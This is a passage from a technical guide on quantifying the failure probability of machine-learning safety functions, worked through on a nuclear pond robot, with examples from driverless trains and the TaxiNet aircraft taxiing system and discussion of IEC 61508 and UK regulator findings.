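The same dependence affects Anderson's total even without credit for the classifier, because most of the four demands a year are approaches that the classifier missed. In the example, turbid water accounts for 0.1% of all approaches but 2% of the approaches that the classifier missed. The sensor's pfd on those missed approaches is 1.8 × 10⁻³, also 18 times its average. Four demands a year would then give 7 × 10⁻³ accidents a year from missed detections alone, or one in about 140 years. Multiplying the demand rate by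 the sensor's average pfd of 10⁻⁴ can therefore understate the accident rate, even if that average is correct.

### A guard that may be perfect

Dependence between two channels is easier to handle if one is simple enough that it might never fail. Littlewood and Rushby proved a theorem for this case, in which either channel alone can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and has a pfd of *p*_A. Channel B is simple and has a probability of imperfection of *p*_B, the chance that it contains any fault that could make it fail.

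| Channel A on this demand | Channel B | Does the system fail? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works | Perfect | No |
| Works | Imperfect | No |
| Fails | Perfect | No |
| Fails | Imperfect | Assume that it always does |

Only the last row contributes, so:

P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

Multiplying is valid here because imperfection is a fixed property of channel B, so an assessor who learns that B has a fault somewhere learns nothing about any particular demand. By contrast, if B fails on a particular demand, that demand is probably difficult, and A is more likely to fail on it too. The theorem also assumes the worst case, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so no covariance is needed.

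The collision sensor and the formally verified decision component are in series, because even a perfect program cannot avoid a wall that the sensor missed. The limit on the function's failure probability is therefore the sum of the sensor's pfd and the probability that the program is imperfect. With a sensor pfd of 10⁻⁴ and a 1% probability of imperfection, this is 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻². Applying the theorem with the sensor as channel A and the decision component as channel B would wrongly give 10⁻⁶, which is about 10,000 times lower.

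The theorem does apply to Method 2 with the whisker guard beside it. Channel A is all of Method 2, including its sensors and motors, and has a pfd of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Channel B is the guard, which has its own means of detecting the wall and stopping the robot. If the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the guard's design is faulty, both channels fail together on at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ of demands.

The developer again has to include hardware failures, which matter for a guard made of switches and relays. If worn or broken parts disable the guard on 1% of demands, independently of Method 2, they add another 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability.

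**Doubts that affect both channels.** The theorem assumes known values of *p*_A and *p*_B, but an assessor can only estimate them, and the two estimates may be linked. If Method 2 fails a test because its designers underestimated how far the robot coasts, the assessor should also worry about the guard, which relies on the same estimate. Littlewood and Rushby put all such worries into one term, *C*, the probability of a cause that defeats both channels:

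P(system fails) ≤ *C* + *P*_A × *P*_B

They suggest setting *C* to 10⁻⁵, which is the limit on claims about common-cause faults in UK civil nuclear systems. With a *P*_A of 10⁻³ and a *P*_B of 10⁻², the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from *C*. For the pond robot, adding 10⁻⁵ to the two terms of 3 × 10⁻⁶ each gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year at four demands a year. This is a twentieth of Anderson's total for Method 2 alone, and it would meet the limit in the slides for a dose of 10 mSv. A better guard would hardly reduce the total, because *C* now makes up more than 60% of it.

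An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how a shared cause can make a backup fail. Two engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between tanks. The one in charge issued correct commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer used its readings only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer, which affected the requirements for both the fuel control and the warning system. They conclude that a monitor should check the properties that the safety case depends on, such as fuel in the right tanks, as well as the component's own specification. On the pond robot, a monitor that enforced the faulty one-metre rule would repeat the decision program's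 mistake.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose chance of failure is extremely small but not zero. This describes most equipment more realistically.

The pond robot is a fairly easy case for this kind of protection because a whisker only has to touch a wall. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also favour simple guards around AI, but note that a guard often needs AI itself to perceive its surroundings, as in a self-driving car that has to recognise other vehicles.

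### Six cameras on a driverless train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates the failure probability of a whole function that does rely on a neural network. The claim of fewer than 10⁻⁷ hazardous failures an hour, described earlier, comes from this analysis. GoA 4 is the highest grade of railway automation, with no staff on board.

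Each of the train's three detection modules has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes as soon as the modules disagree, so an obstacle goes undetected only if all six channels miss it.

Gleirscher and colleagues drew a fault tree for one module and turned its design into a Markov model, which describes the module as a set of states with a rate for each change of state. A probabilistic model checker then calculated how likely the module was to miss an obstacle without raising an error. The researchers left the two channels' miss rates as variables so that a developer could insert measured values later. They judged from published results that neither rate would currently be below 2%, and used 4% as an example.

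| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One module misses an obstacle | 0.04 × 0.04 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| All three modules miss it | (1.6 × 10⁻³)³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Obstacles or degraded images per hour | 2 ÷ 24 | 0.083 |
| Hazardous failures per hour | 0.083 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The result is almost 300 times better than the target. The paper gives a single module's hazard rate as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This error does not affect the final result, which is calculated directly from the 1.6 × 10⁻³.

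Independence between the channels matters much more. Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing it by identifying which pixels each channel relied on, then checking statistically whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain or restructure the network. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a grey object against grey ballast at dusk, so the test gives only indirect evidence about whether they miss the same obstacles.

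They also set aside fog, snow and sandstorms, the one common cause they consider unavoidable, because they expect at least one channel to detect that its images are unusable and stop the train. That is plausible for dense fog, but in light fog the images may look normal while a distant obstacle has too little contrast to detect.

The calculation is very sensitive to such cases. If all six channels missed one obstacle in 10,000 without an alarm, the hazard rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, more than 80 times the target. To meet the target, they must miss fewer than about one obstacle in 830,000 in this way. Showing this by direct testing, at 95% confidence, would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss.

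Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the European railway standard accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, not against the systematic errors of a trained network. They therefore rely on a newer standard for autonomous products, ANSI/UL 4600.

Later work on trains has focused on the wider safety argument. Siemens took part in safe.trAIn, a €23 million project for driverless regional trains that ran from 2022 to 2024, and planned to use Zeller's extended fault trees there. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reviews the state of the discussion about the safety argument.

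### From a confusion matrix to an accident probability

The train calculation treats each obstacle as a single event, but a robot or aircraft under continuous control makes many small decisions. One wrong reading may do no harm if the next is right, while several in a row may cause an accident. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates the probability of failure over many such decisions for an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network, TaxiNet, to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway.

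TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. Păsăreanu and colleagues first divided both estimates into a few ranges. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true value. The result is a confusion matrix, shown here for the heading:

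| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For example, an aircraft heading right appears to be heading left in 211 of 1,972 images, or 10.7%. These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a model that also contains the controller's rules and the aircraft's movement. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the chance that the aircraft will move more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees within a given number of steps.

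The first two steps are simple enough to calculate by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, and the controller has a 27% probability of mistakenly turning it right. If the aircraft is then right of the line and heading right, the controller has a 3.7% probability of turning it further right, past the heading limit. Including the much smaller chance of the same error to the left, the probability that the aircraft exceeds the limit by the second decision is about 1%. The network estimates the heading correctly in only 70% of images, so most of its early mistakes are harmless.

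Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, a set of rules that reject an image when activity inside the network resembles its activity during earlier mistakes. The guard accepted 82% of the images. Accuracy on those was 76% for heading and 66% for distance, compared with 70% and 62% without the guard. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The guard reduced the calculated probability of an accident.

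The model draws each error and each rejection independently, so it gives ten rejections in a row a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But if low sun caused the first rejection, it would probably cause the next nine as well. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes representative images and conditions that do not change over time.

The later paper *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate confusion matrix for each lighting condition, and the matrices differ greatly. The excerpt below covers four of the network's possible outputs for an aircraft that is on the centre line and heading straight.

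| Estimated position and heading | Bright images | Dark images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centre, straight (correct) | 964 | 499 |
| Centre, heading left | 44 | 621 |
| Centre, heading right | 30 | 14 |
| Left of centre, straight | 18 | 13 |

In the dark, the network gave one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. A single matrix for both conditions would spread these errors over all journeys, but a real aircraft would encounter them one after another on the same dark taxiway.

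*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from the worst case. It works out which sequences of network outputs would keep the aircraft safe, then uses a monitor to stop the system when the outputs depart from them. This does not require a representative set of images, but the aircraft stops more often if the network is poor. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) aims for perception models that err on the safe side. Pasareanu's slides, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, list systems that combine a camera with lidar as future work. The pond robot might use this combination.

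A similar model of the pond robot could replace the classifier and the sonar with their measured miss rates, keep the decision program's actual rules, and add the distance the robot travels between readings. The cloudiness of the water should be part of the model's state and stay the same throughout an approach. Otherwise the model would pick the cloudiness at random again for each image.

### How uncertainty in the inputs affects the total

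The accident frequency is the demand rate multiplied by the sum of the three pfds. An error in the demand rate therefore changes the result by the same proportion, while an error in one pfd matters most when that pfd is the largest of the three.

| Change to Anderson's figures, all read per demand | Accidents a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Demand rate ten times higher | 1.2 × 10⁻² |
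| Sensor ten times worse | 4.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Sensor ten times better | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

Making the sensor ten times better removes only 30% of the accidents, because the other two parts still contribute 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Suppose tests show with 95% confidence that each of the three pfds is below 10⁻⁴, and records show with 95% confidence that there are fewer than four demands a year. Each of these four statements carries a 5% doubt, and the doubts can add up to 20%, so the total of 1.2 × 10⁻³ failures a year has a guaranteed confidence of only 80%. To reach 95% overall, the developer could show each of the four figures with 98.75% confidence, which would raise the number of failure-free tests for each part from about 30,000 to about 43,800.

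Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", for two channels that back each other up. If an assessor is 95% confident that channel A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that channel B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. The rule does not require the two beliefs to be independent. But it leaves a 15% chance that the system's pfd is higher, without limiting how much higher, so the assessor cannot use 10⁻⁸ as the average pfd.

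Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the whole TaxiNet system from the counts in its confusion matrices. PRISM could analyse 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, but FACT could not analyse more than four within two hours.

If the images are independent, the 10.7% entry in the hand calculation has a 95% interval of about 9.3% to 12.1%, so the calculated probability of exceeding the heading limit by the second decision ranges from about 0.85% to 1.1%. One cell of the matrix is empty because the network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but the true rate of that error could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. The FACT analysis left out errors that were not observed, so its intervals do not cover them.

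Sediment can increase both the number of demands and the sensor's pfd, in which case multiplying their averages underestimates the accident rate. Suppose that in four years out of five the pond is calm, with two demands a year and a sensor pfd of 10⁻⁴. In the fifth year, work in the pond stirs up sediment, and there are 12 demands with a pfd of 10⁻³. The averages are four demands a year and a pfd of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, which multiply to 1.1 × 10⁻³ accidents a year, but the true average is 2.6 × 10⁻³. The developer can avoid this error by averaging the pfd over demands instead of years, which gives the fifth year more weight because most demands occur in it.

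**Doubt about the model itself.** The largest uncertainty may be whether the calculation describes the real robot. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that it does, and that the function's pfd is then 3 × 10⁻⁴. In the remaining 1% of cases, a wrong requirement or an overlooked shared cause raises the pfd to 0.1. The average is:

0.99 × 3 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻³

This is more than four times the calculated pfd, and at four demands a year it gives about 5 × 10⁻³ accidents per year. Improving the sensor would barely change that figure. To reduce the contribution from a wrong model to 10⁻⁴, which is each part's allowance, the assessor would need to be 99.9% confident in the model.

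## Independent review, regulatory acceptance and keeping the claim valid in service

That level of confidence has to come partly from people who did not build the robot. According to the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the third edition of its standard IEC 61508 will set levels of independence for these people and describe in more detail the competence they need.

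Reviewers need to see everything the claim depends on in one place, but Anderson's case spreads it over many linked pages. With every figure read per demand, the top claim is that Method 2 fails on at most 3 × 10⁻⁴ of demands and so allows at most 1.2 × 10⁻³ accidents a year. The table lists what this claim depends on.

| Subclaim | Figure | Evidence | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demands are rare | 4 a year | Test approaches and logs of the classifier's misses | The water stays like the water in the tests |
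| The collision sensor detects the obstacle | 10⁻⁴ | Proof tests, software analysis, trials with the pond's obstacles | Obstacles that the classifier misses are no harder for the sensor |
| The decision component responds correctly in time | 10⁻⁴ | Model checking, tests on the robot's hardware, deliberate faults | The requirement leaves enough room to turn |
| The controller and motors carry out the turn | 10⁻⁴ | Deliberate faults, relay tests | Power can always be cut |
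| The classifier cannot block or delay the other parts | None given | Proof of the override, timing measurements | The design includes the timer |
| The function causes few accidents itself | None given | False alarm tests in open water | Few unnecessary turns end in a collision |

The last two rows are easy to leave out because they contribute nothing to Anderson's total, yet either could outweigh the other four.

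ONR used three claims for the mock safety cases in its 2026 workshops: the requirements are defined well enough, the system meets them at first, and it will still meet them in future. Every row needs all three. A decision program with the one-metre rule satisfies the second claim but not the first, because the robot needs 1.5 metres. A sonar that slowly weakens satisfies the first two but not the third.

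### Questions for the assessor

| Question | Sign that nobody has answered it |
| --- | --- |
| What counts as a demand? | The classifier's success rate reduces both the demand rate and the pfd |
| Is each figure per demand or per year? | The units have no definition, or the total differs from the sum of its parts |
| Do the tests match the pond? | The developer split one image collection into training and test sets |
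| How often does the classifier miss a whole approach? | The evidence contains only accuracy per image |
| Does the verified property prevent the accident? | The property still holds after someone deletes the command to turn |
| Is the verified program the one on the robot? | The proof and the installed software have no matching version numbers |
| What could defeat two parts together? | Someone multiplied two failure rates without a term for shared causes |
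| Who set the pass mark, and when? | The pass mark is dated after the test |
| What would make the operator withdraw the claim? | No number of demands or near misses triggers a review |

An assessor can check several of these by making a deliberate change, such as deleting the turn command from a copy of the decision program, and rerunning the verification.

The operator has to be able to ask its suppliers the same questions. ONR points out that an operator can delegate some governance to a contractor but remains legally accountable. It also warns that a supplier may regard its training data as intellectual property. If the contract gives the operator no access to that data, nobody outside the supplier can check whether it includes examples from turbid water, so the operator should agree access before buying the classifier.

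### The dispute over process-based claims

The hardest item to review is the figure of 10⁻⁴ for the decision component, which is based on how engineers would develop and verify it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, objects to treating software this way. Unlike hardware parts, which fail at random, software fails because of faults in its design. Khlaaf gives the example of a program in which two threads (parts that run at the same time) wrongly use the same variable. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the underlying design errors. Khlaaf also argues that machine learning makes both problems worse.

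The objection is too broad for a function that acts on demand. Suppose the decision program always turns the wrong way when there are obstacles on both sides. Its behaviour is not random, but the operator cannot predict which demands will involve obstacles on both sides. If one demand in 5,000 does, the program has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 2 × 10⁻⁴. That figure is meaningful, and testers could estimate it by choosing demands at random from the operational profile.

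Khlaaf's argument is stronger when the only evidence is the development process. Careful reviews make faults less likely, but a record of them doesn't show how often any remaining fault would matter. Results from earlier, similar programs could support a numerical claim, but only a modest one. If 29 comparable programs had all turned out to be free of dangerous faults, the assessor could be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten such programs has a dangerous fault. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 programs, all free of dangerous faults.

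The 10⁻⁴ figure is still useful in practice, because ONR's pairing of it with SIL 4 techniques gives operators and inspectors a shared starting point when 30,000 failure-free tests are impractical. But the pairing is a convention, and a developer can fall short of the figure for years without anyone noticing.

According to IEC's list of changes, the new edition of IEC 61508 distinguishes more sharply between the SIL a function requires and the *systematic capability* a part has achieved. Systematic capability is a rating of the measures taken against design faults, not a failure rate. Reaching the highest rating for the decision component therefore does not mean the developer has measured a pfd of 10⁻⁴.

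Process evidence is most defensible as a starting point for tests. An assessor who is 90% confident after reviewing the development and the proof would need about 390 failure-free demands to reach 10⁻⁴, as calculated earlier. Until someone has run those tests, Anderson's figure is best treated as a target.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, raises the possibility of replacing the two legs of the UK justification with more detailed claims about a system's properties. One such claim for the pond robot would be "the program turns within 0.2 seconds of an obstacle signal". A reviewer could test this directly, but could not do so with "the team followed SIL 4 techniques".

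### Arguing the target and ALARP separately

UK law also requires the developer to reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A safety case that covers both this requirement and the numerical target in one argument can hide a gap, because a long account of good practice may distract readers from a missing test result. The author can avoid this by splitting the argument near the top into two branches, one for the numerical target and one for ALARP, each with its own evidence.

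For the classifier, the target branch relies on final tests, with a stated confidence level, on images that nobody used during development. The ALARP branch covers the choices made while specifying, training and analysing the network. These choices rarely have a fixed pass mark, so the developer keeps improving the network for as long as the gains justify the effort, and records when the gains level off. Experience in service contributes to both branches because it can reveal possible improvements and show that the pond no longer matches the test conditions.

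Suppose four successive rounds of training give miss rates of 4%, 2%, 1.6% and 1.5%. The levelling off supports the claim that more training is not worthwhile, but the classifier still does not meet a 1% target. Another developer might meet the target by completing 299 approaches without a failure, but have a weak ALARP branch in its safety argument because it never tried a brighter lamp.

Showing that further training no longer improves the network is a weaker test than the UK's requirement of gross disproportion, which also applies to measures outside the network. Training may have stopped helping even though adding a set of whiskers would prevent most of the remaining accidents.

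### How far ONR's findings reach

ONR's encouraging findings of April 2026 have a narrow basis. It worked for seven months with four nuclear operators, other regulators and AI specialists on the weld and waste applications described earlier. Every system stayed fixed after training. ONR acknowledges that it had limited information and that the short schedule affected the depth of the work.

The pond robot's classifier is also narrow, fixed and image-based, but the robot has about a second to turn, while a radiographer can take time over a doubtful weld. A developer could not cite the workshops as approval, because an independent regulatory team will assess any real application. ONR plans to review progress with its partners in early 2027.

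Adelard judged in March 2026 that the nuclear industry was still early in the first of three phases, which is for identifying gaps and lasts one or two years. It expects AI to be accepted first in low-integrity applications, during the second phase (years one to five), and in critical systems only during the third (years three to ten). The pace will depend on research and on how much the industry wants the technology.

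Adelard also proposes starting with systems that have limited or no control over equipment, and it sorts applications by how well the rest of the system can contain the AI's failures. Different versions of the pond robot would fall into different groups.

| Adelard's group | Possible version of the pond robot |
| --- | --- |
| Minimal safety risk, because the AI cannot interfere with safety functions | The classifier helps with mapping but has no vote |
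| Safety-related, with failures that guards and monitors can contain | Method 2 with the whisker guard |
| Safety-related and hard to contain, but with tolerable consequences | Method 2 alone, with a dose below 2 mSv |
| Safety-critical, with tight restrictions on the AI | Method 2 where a collision could cause a serious release |

The classifier does not fit in the first group, although Anderson's "unclaimed support" might seem to put it there. Adelard wants a tangible argument that components in that group do not interfere, and a classifier that can turn the robot towards a wall does.

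### Standards that are not finished

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not address how to develop or assure machine-learning models, as Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, note. The third edition will refer to AI, but mostly by directing developers elsewhere. It sorts software into three technology classes:

- Class I is software that engineers can develop and review fully under existing safety standards.
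- Class II does not fit those standards completely, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and methods for achieving them.
- Class III has no such set of methods yet.

*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the British standards body BSI, includes a draft of the first part's scope. In that draft, the standard is sufficient on its own for Class I, but applies to Class II only together with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, developers could use SILs for the hardware that runs the software. The pond robot's rule program probably belongs in Class I, since reviewers can read its rules and tools can check them. The classifier would be in Class II at best.

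TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469, a 2024 ISO/IEC technical report titled *Artificial intelligence*. TR 5469 gives guidance on three arrangements, all of which came up in the discussion of the pond robot: AI inside a safety function, as in Method 2; a conventional safety function that protects against AI-controlled equipment, as in Method 1; and AI that helps engineers develop a safety function, such as a language model that writes proofs.

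The successor covers the same topics but adds requirements. Its first part is for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Voting on the first part of IEC 61508 closed only in November. A developer building the pond robot now would have to argue from drafts and guidance, and should expect to revisit the argument when the final texts appear.

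### What a railway project could not demonstrate

In the safe.trAIn project, Zeller and Schnitzer tried to build a complete argument for a learned obstacle detector on a driverless regional train. They started from a list of 22 known concerns about AI, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. For each relevant concern, they looked for evidence that the developers had dealt with it. Established methods were available for many of them, but the project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with these four:

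| Concern | What was missing | Equivalent in the pond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic images differ from real ones | Any published demonstration that the difference is small enough | Simulated sediment in training images |
| The network fails in unusual cases | Ways to find those cases, and a reliable detector of unfamiliar scenes | A cable hanging in front of a reflection |
| The network's uncertainty | The project did not address it | An unclear image in glare |
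| Conditions drift during service | A trial of existing drift monitors on the train | A camera window that slowly clouds over |

Even where a method existed, experts often had to choose the pass mark. A test may give a robustness score of 0.9, but nobody can calculate how many collisions that score prevents. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend that railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists set such limits together. This is sensible, but the limits are still judgements, so passing all the tests does not establish a pfd.

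An assessor can use the list as a set of prompts, but Zeller and Schnitzer do not claim that such lists are complete. They dismissed the concern that what counts as an obstacle might change, because people will not evolve during the life of a train. A pond operator could not dismiss it so easily, because clearing the pond will uncover objects that nobody has photographed.

### What to record in service

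Waiting for accidents is a poor way to check the claim. Even if the true accident rate were ten times Anderson's 1.2 × 10⁻³ a year, the robot would have an 89% chance of going ten years without one. The operator therefore has to record events that happen more often than accidents.

| Event | How the operator can recognise it | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | A separate positioning system shows a wall nearby, but the classifier reports nothing | The demand rate |
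| False alarm | The robot turns where the survey map shows open water | The limit on unnecessary turns |
| Sensor miss | The robot is close to a known wall and the sonar reports nothing | The sensor's pfd |
| Intervention | A monitor or watchdog cuts the power | The decision component |
| Near miss | The robot avoids the wall by less than the planned margin | The stopping distance and delays |

If a monitor successfully stops the robot because the decision program chose a wrong action, the program still contains a fault, and any argument that it was probably perfect no longer holds.

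If demands occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing at least *k* of them:

P(at least *k*) = 1 − sum of e^(−λ)λⁱ ÷ *i*! for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1

The next table uses the predicted four a year. Its last column multiplies the count by the function's pfd of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

| Demands in a year | Chance of at least this many if the prediction is right | New estimate of accidents a year |
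| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 21% | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 8 | 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 9 | 2% | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 0.8% | 3 × 10⁻³ |

Ten demands in a year would be strong evidence that the prediction was too low. The true rate would still be uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 18 demands a year. The estimate of 3 × 10⁻³ also assumes that the pfd has not changed. If murkier water caused the extra demands, the sensor is probably performing worse too.

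An operator who reviewed the safety case whenever a year brought nine or more demands would rarely do so needlessly, but would often react too late. If the true rate had doubled from four to eight demands a year, there would still be a 59% chance of seeing fewer than nine that year. Tracking warning signs that occur more often would help the operator detect a change sooner. Suppose the classifier normally detects the wall late, though still in time, on ten approaches a quarter. If that rate had not changed, the chance of 20 or more late detections in a quarter would be about 0.3%, so a count that high would alert the operator to a probable change within three months.

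The pfd is much harder to confirm. Showing 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence requires about 10,000 demands without a failure. At four demands a year, that would take 2,500 years, or 250 years with ten identical robots in similar ponds. A single early failure, however, would be strong evidence that the claimed pfd was too low, because a function that met the claim would have only about a 3% chance of failing within its first 100 demands.

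### After retraining or a move to another pond

Any change can invalidate some of the evidence. ONR expects operators to assess the effect of each change and does not think every change calls for complete revalidation. For the pond robot, the main cases might look like this:

| Change | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that may still apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained classifier | Misses, false alarms, and the sensor's pfd on the new set of missed approaches | The proof of the decision program, relay tests |
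| New decision rule | The proof, tests on the hardware, response times | The classifier's miss rate per approach |
| Heavier equipment on board | Coasting distance, and every limit that depends on it | Sensor hardware failure rates |
| Different pond | Demand rate, classifier and sensor tests, dose estimate | The proof, if the requirements still suit the site |

The sensor's pfd is in the first row because retraining changes which obstacles the classifier leaves to the sensor.

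Frequent retraining also limits how low a miss rate the operator can claim. At 200 approaches a year, a developer who retrains every three months collects only about 50 approaches for each version. If none of the 50 is missed, the operator can claim only that the miss rate is below 5.8%. That would allow up to nearly 12 demands a year for each hazard, whereas the case assumes two. Replaying recorded approaches to each new version would add evidence quickly, but the developer must keep those recordings out of the training set.

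ONR requires a fresh assessment when an operator transfers an AI system to another use, even a similar one. General lessons from the first use can speed up the work. The labelling method and test equipment from the first pond would be useful at the second, but the measured miss rate would not.

### Estimating risk when the inputs change

Between formal reassessments, an operator would like to know how well the classifier is doing today, without someone labelling every image. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, propose a way to estimate this. They use a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data, and measure the network's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs in advance. The current error rate is then:

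error rate = share familiar × error on familiar inputs + share unfamiliar × error on unfamiliar inputs

The detector makes mistakes, so the share it flags needs correcting:

share unfamiliar = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the detector flags 90% of unfamiliar approaches and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. If it flags 26% of this month's approaches, the share that is unfamiliar, corrected for the detector's errors, is (0.26 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 20%. If the collision-avoidance function misses 1% of approaches in familiar water and 20% in unfamiliar water, its overall miss rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 20%, or 4.8%. The operator could then expect about 10 missed approaches a year instead of two, and would know this without waiting for the year's count.

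Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues simulated changing conditions with five image collections. The changes had large effects on accuracy, which fell from 91% to 31% on one collection of wildlife photographs when the images came from different cameras. The new method usually estimated accuracy to within 1 to 10 percentage points, much better than assuming the original test result still held. It offered little or no advantage when unfamiliar images were rare.

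Those errors are too large to support the pond robot's claims. An error of 0.01 in the miss rate corresponds to two approaches a year, as many as the case assumes in total, and is 100 times the sensor's allowance of 10⁻⁴. A weak detector makes the errors larger. On the hardest collection, the best detector averaged 61% accuracy across familiar and unfamiliar images. The divisor in the formula is then 0.22, which multiplies any error in the flagged share by about 4.5.

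The method also needs sample images of the unfamiliar conditions. On medical images from three other sources, accuracy ranged from 33% to 74%, so no single accuracy figure for unfamiliar conditions would have been right for all three.

The estimates are good enough for deciding when to stop. In a medical example with illustrative costs, once about 40% of inputs were unfamiliar, a system without the detector cost more than having a clinician check every case. When the detector could trigger a clinician's check, that threshold rose to about 90%. A pond operator could similarly work out how much unfamiliar water should end a survey.

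### Updating the safety case continuously

A warning from a monitor is useful only if someone knows which claims in the safety case it affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes labelling each claim with the monitor that checks its assumptions, the lowest acceptable confidence in the claim, and the estimated cost of replacing its evidence.

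For example, a turbidity meter on the pond robot might record water cloudier than any in the tests. Software would then mark the claims about the classifier and a lidar sensor as reopened, while the proof of the decision program would stay valid. An impact analysis would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers would plan new evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, considering cost and importance to safety, and close each claim when its evidence arrives.

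Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment. Their example is a wheeled robot that visits four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation rises and stops when it becomes critical. When an engineer saves a change to the file of properties that the robot should satisfy, a software plug-in reruns the probabilistic model checker PRISM and rewrites the matching section of the safety case. Engineers still add the monitoring labels and the results from a second verification tool by hand. The monitors, the automatic impact analysis and support for learned components are future work.

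Automatic updating would prevent one common error, a safety case that cites results for an old version of the software. It would not detect a mismatch between the model and the robot. If engineers fitted heavier equipment and nobody changed the coasting distance in the model, the plug-in would update the argument using the wrong distance. A reviewer therefore has to approve changes to the model as well as the new results.

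The operator also needs to decide in advance what the robot may do while a claim is open. If the claim concerns cloudy water, the robot could stay well away from the walls or survey too slowly to cause damage. If neither is possible, it should stay out of the pond until the engineers have finished.
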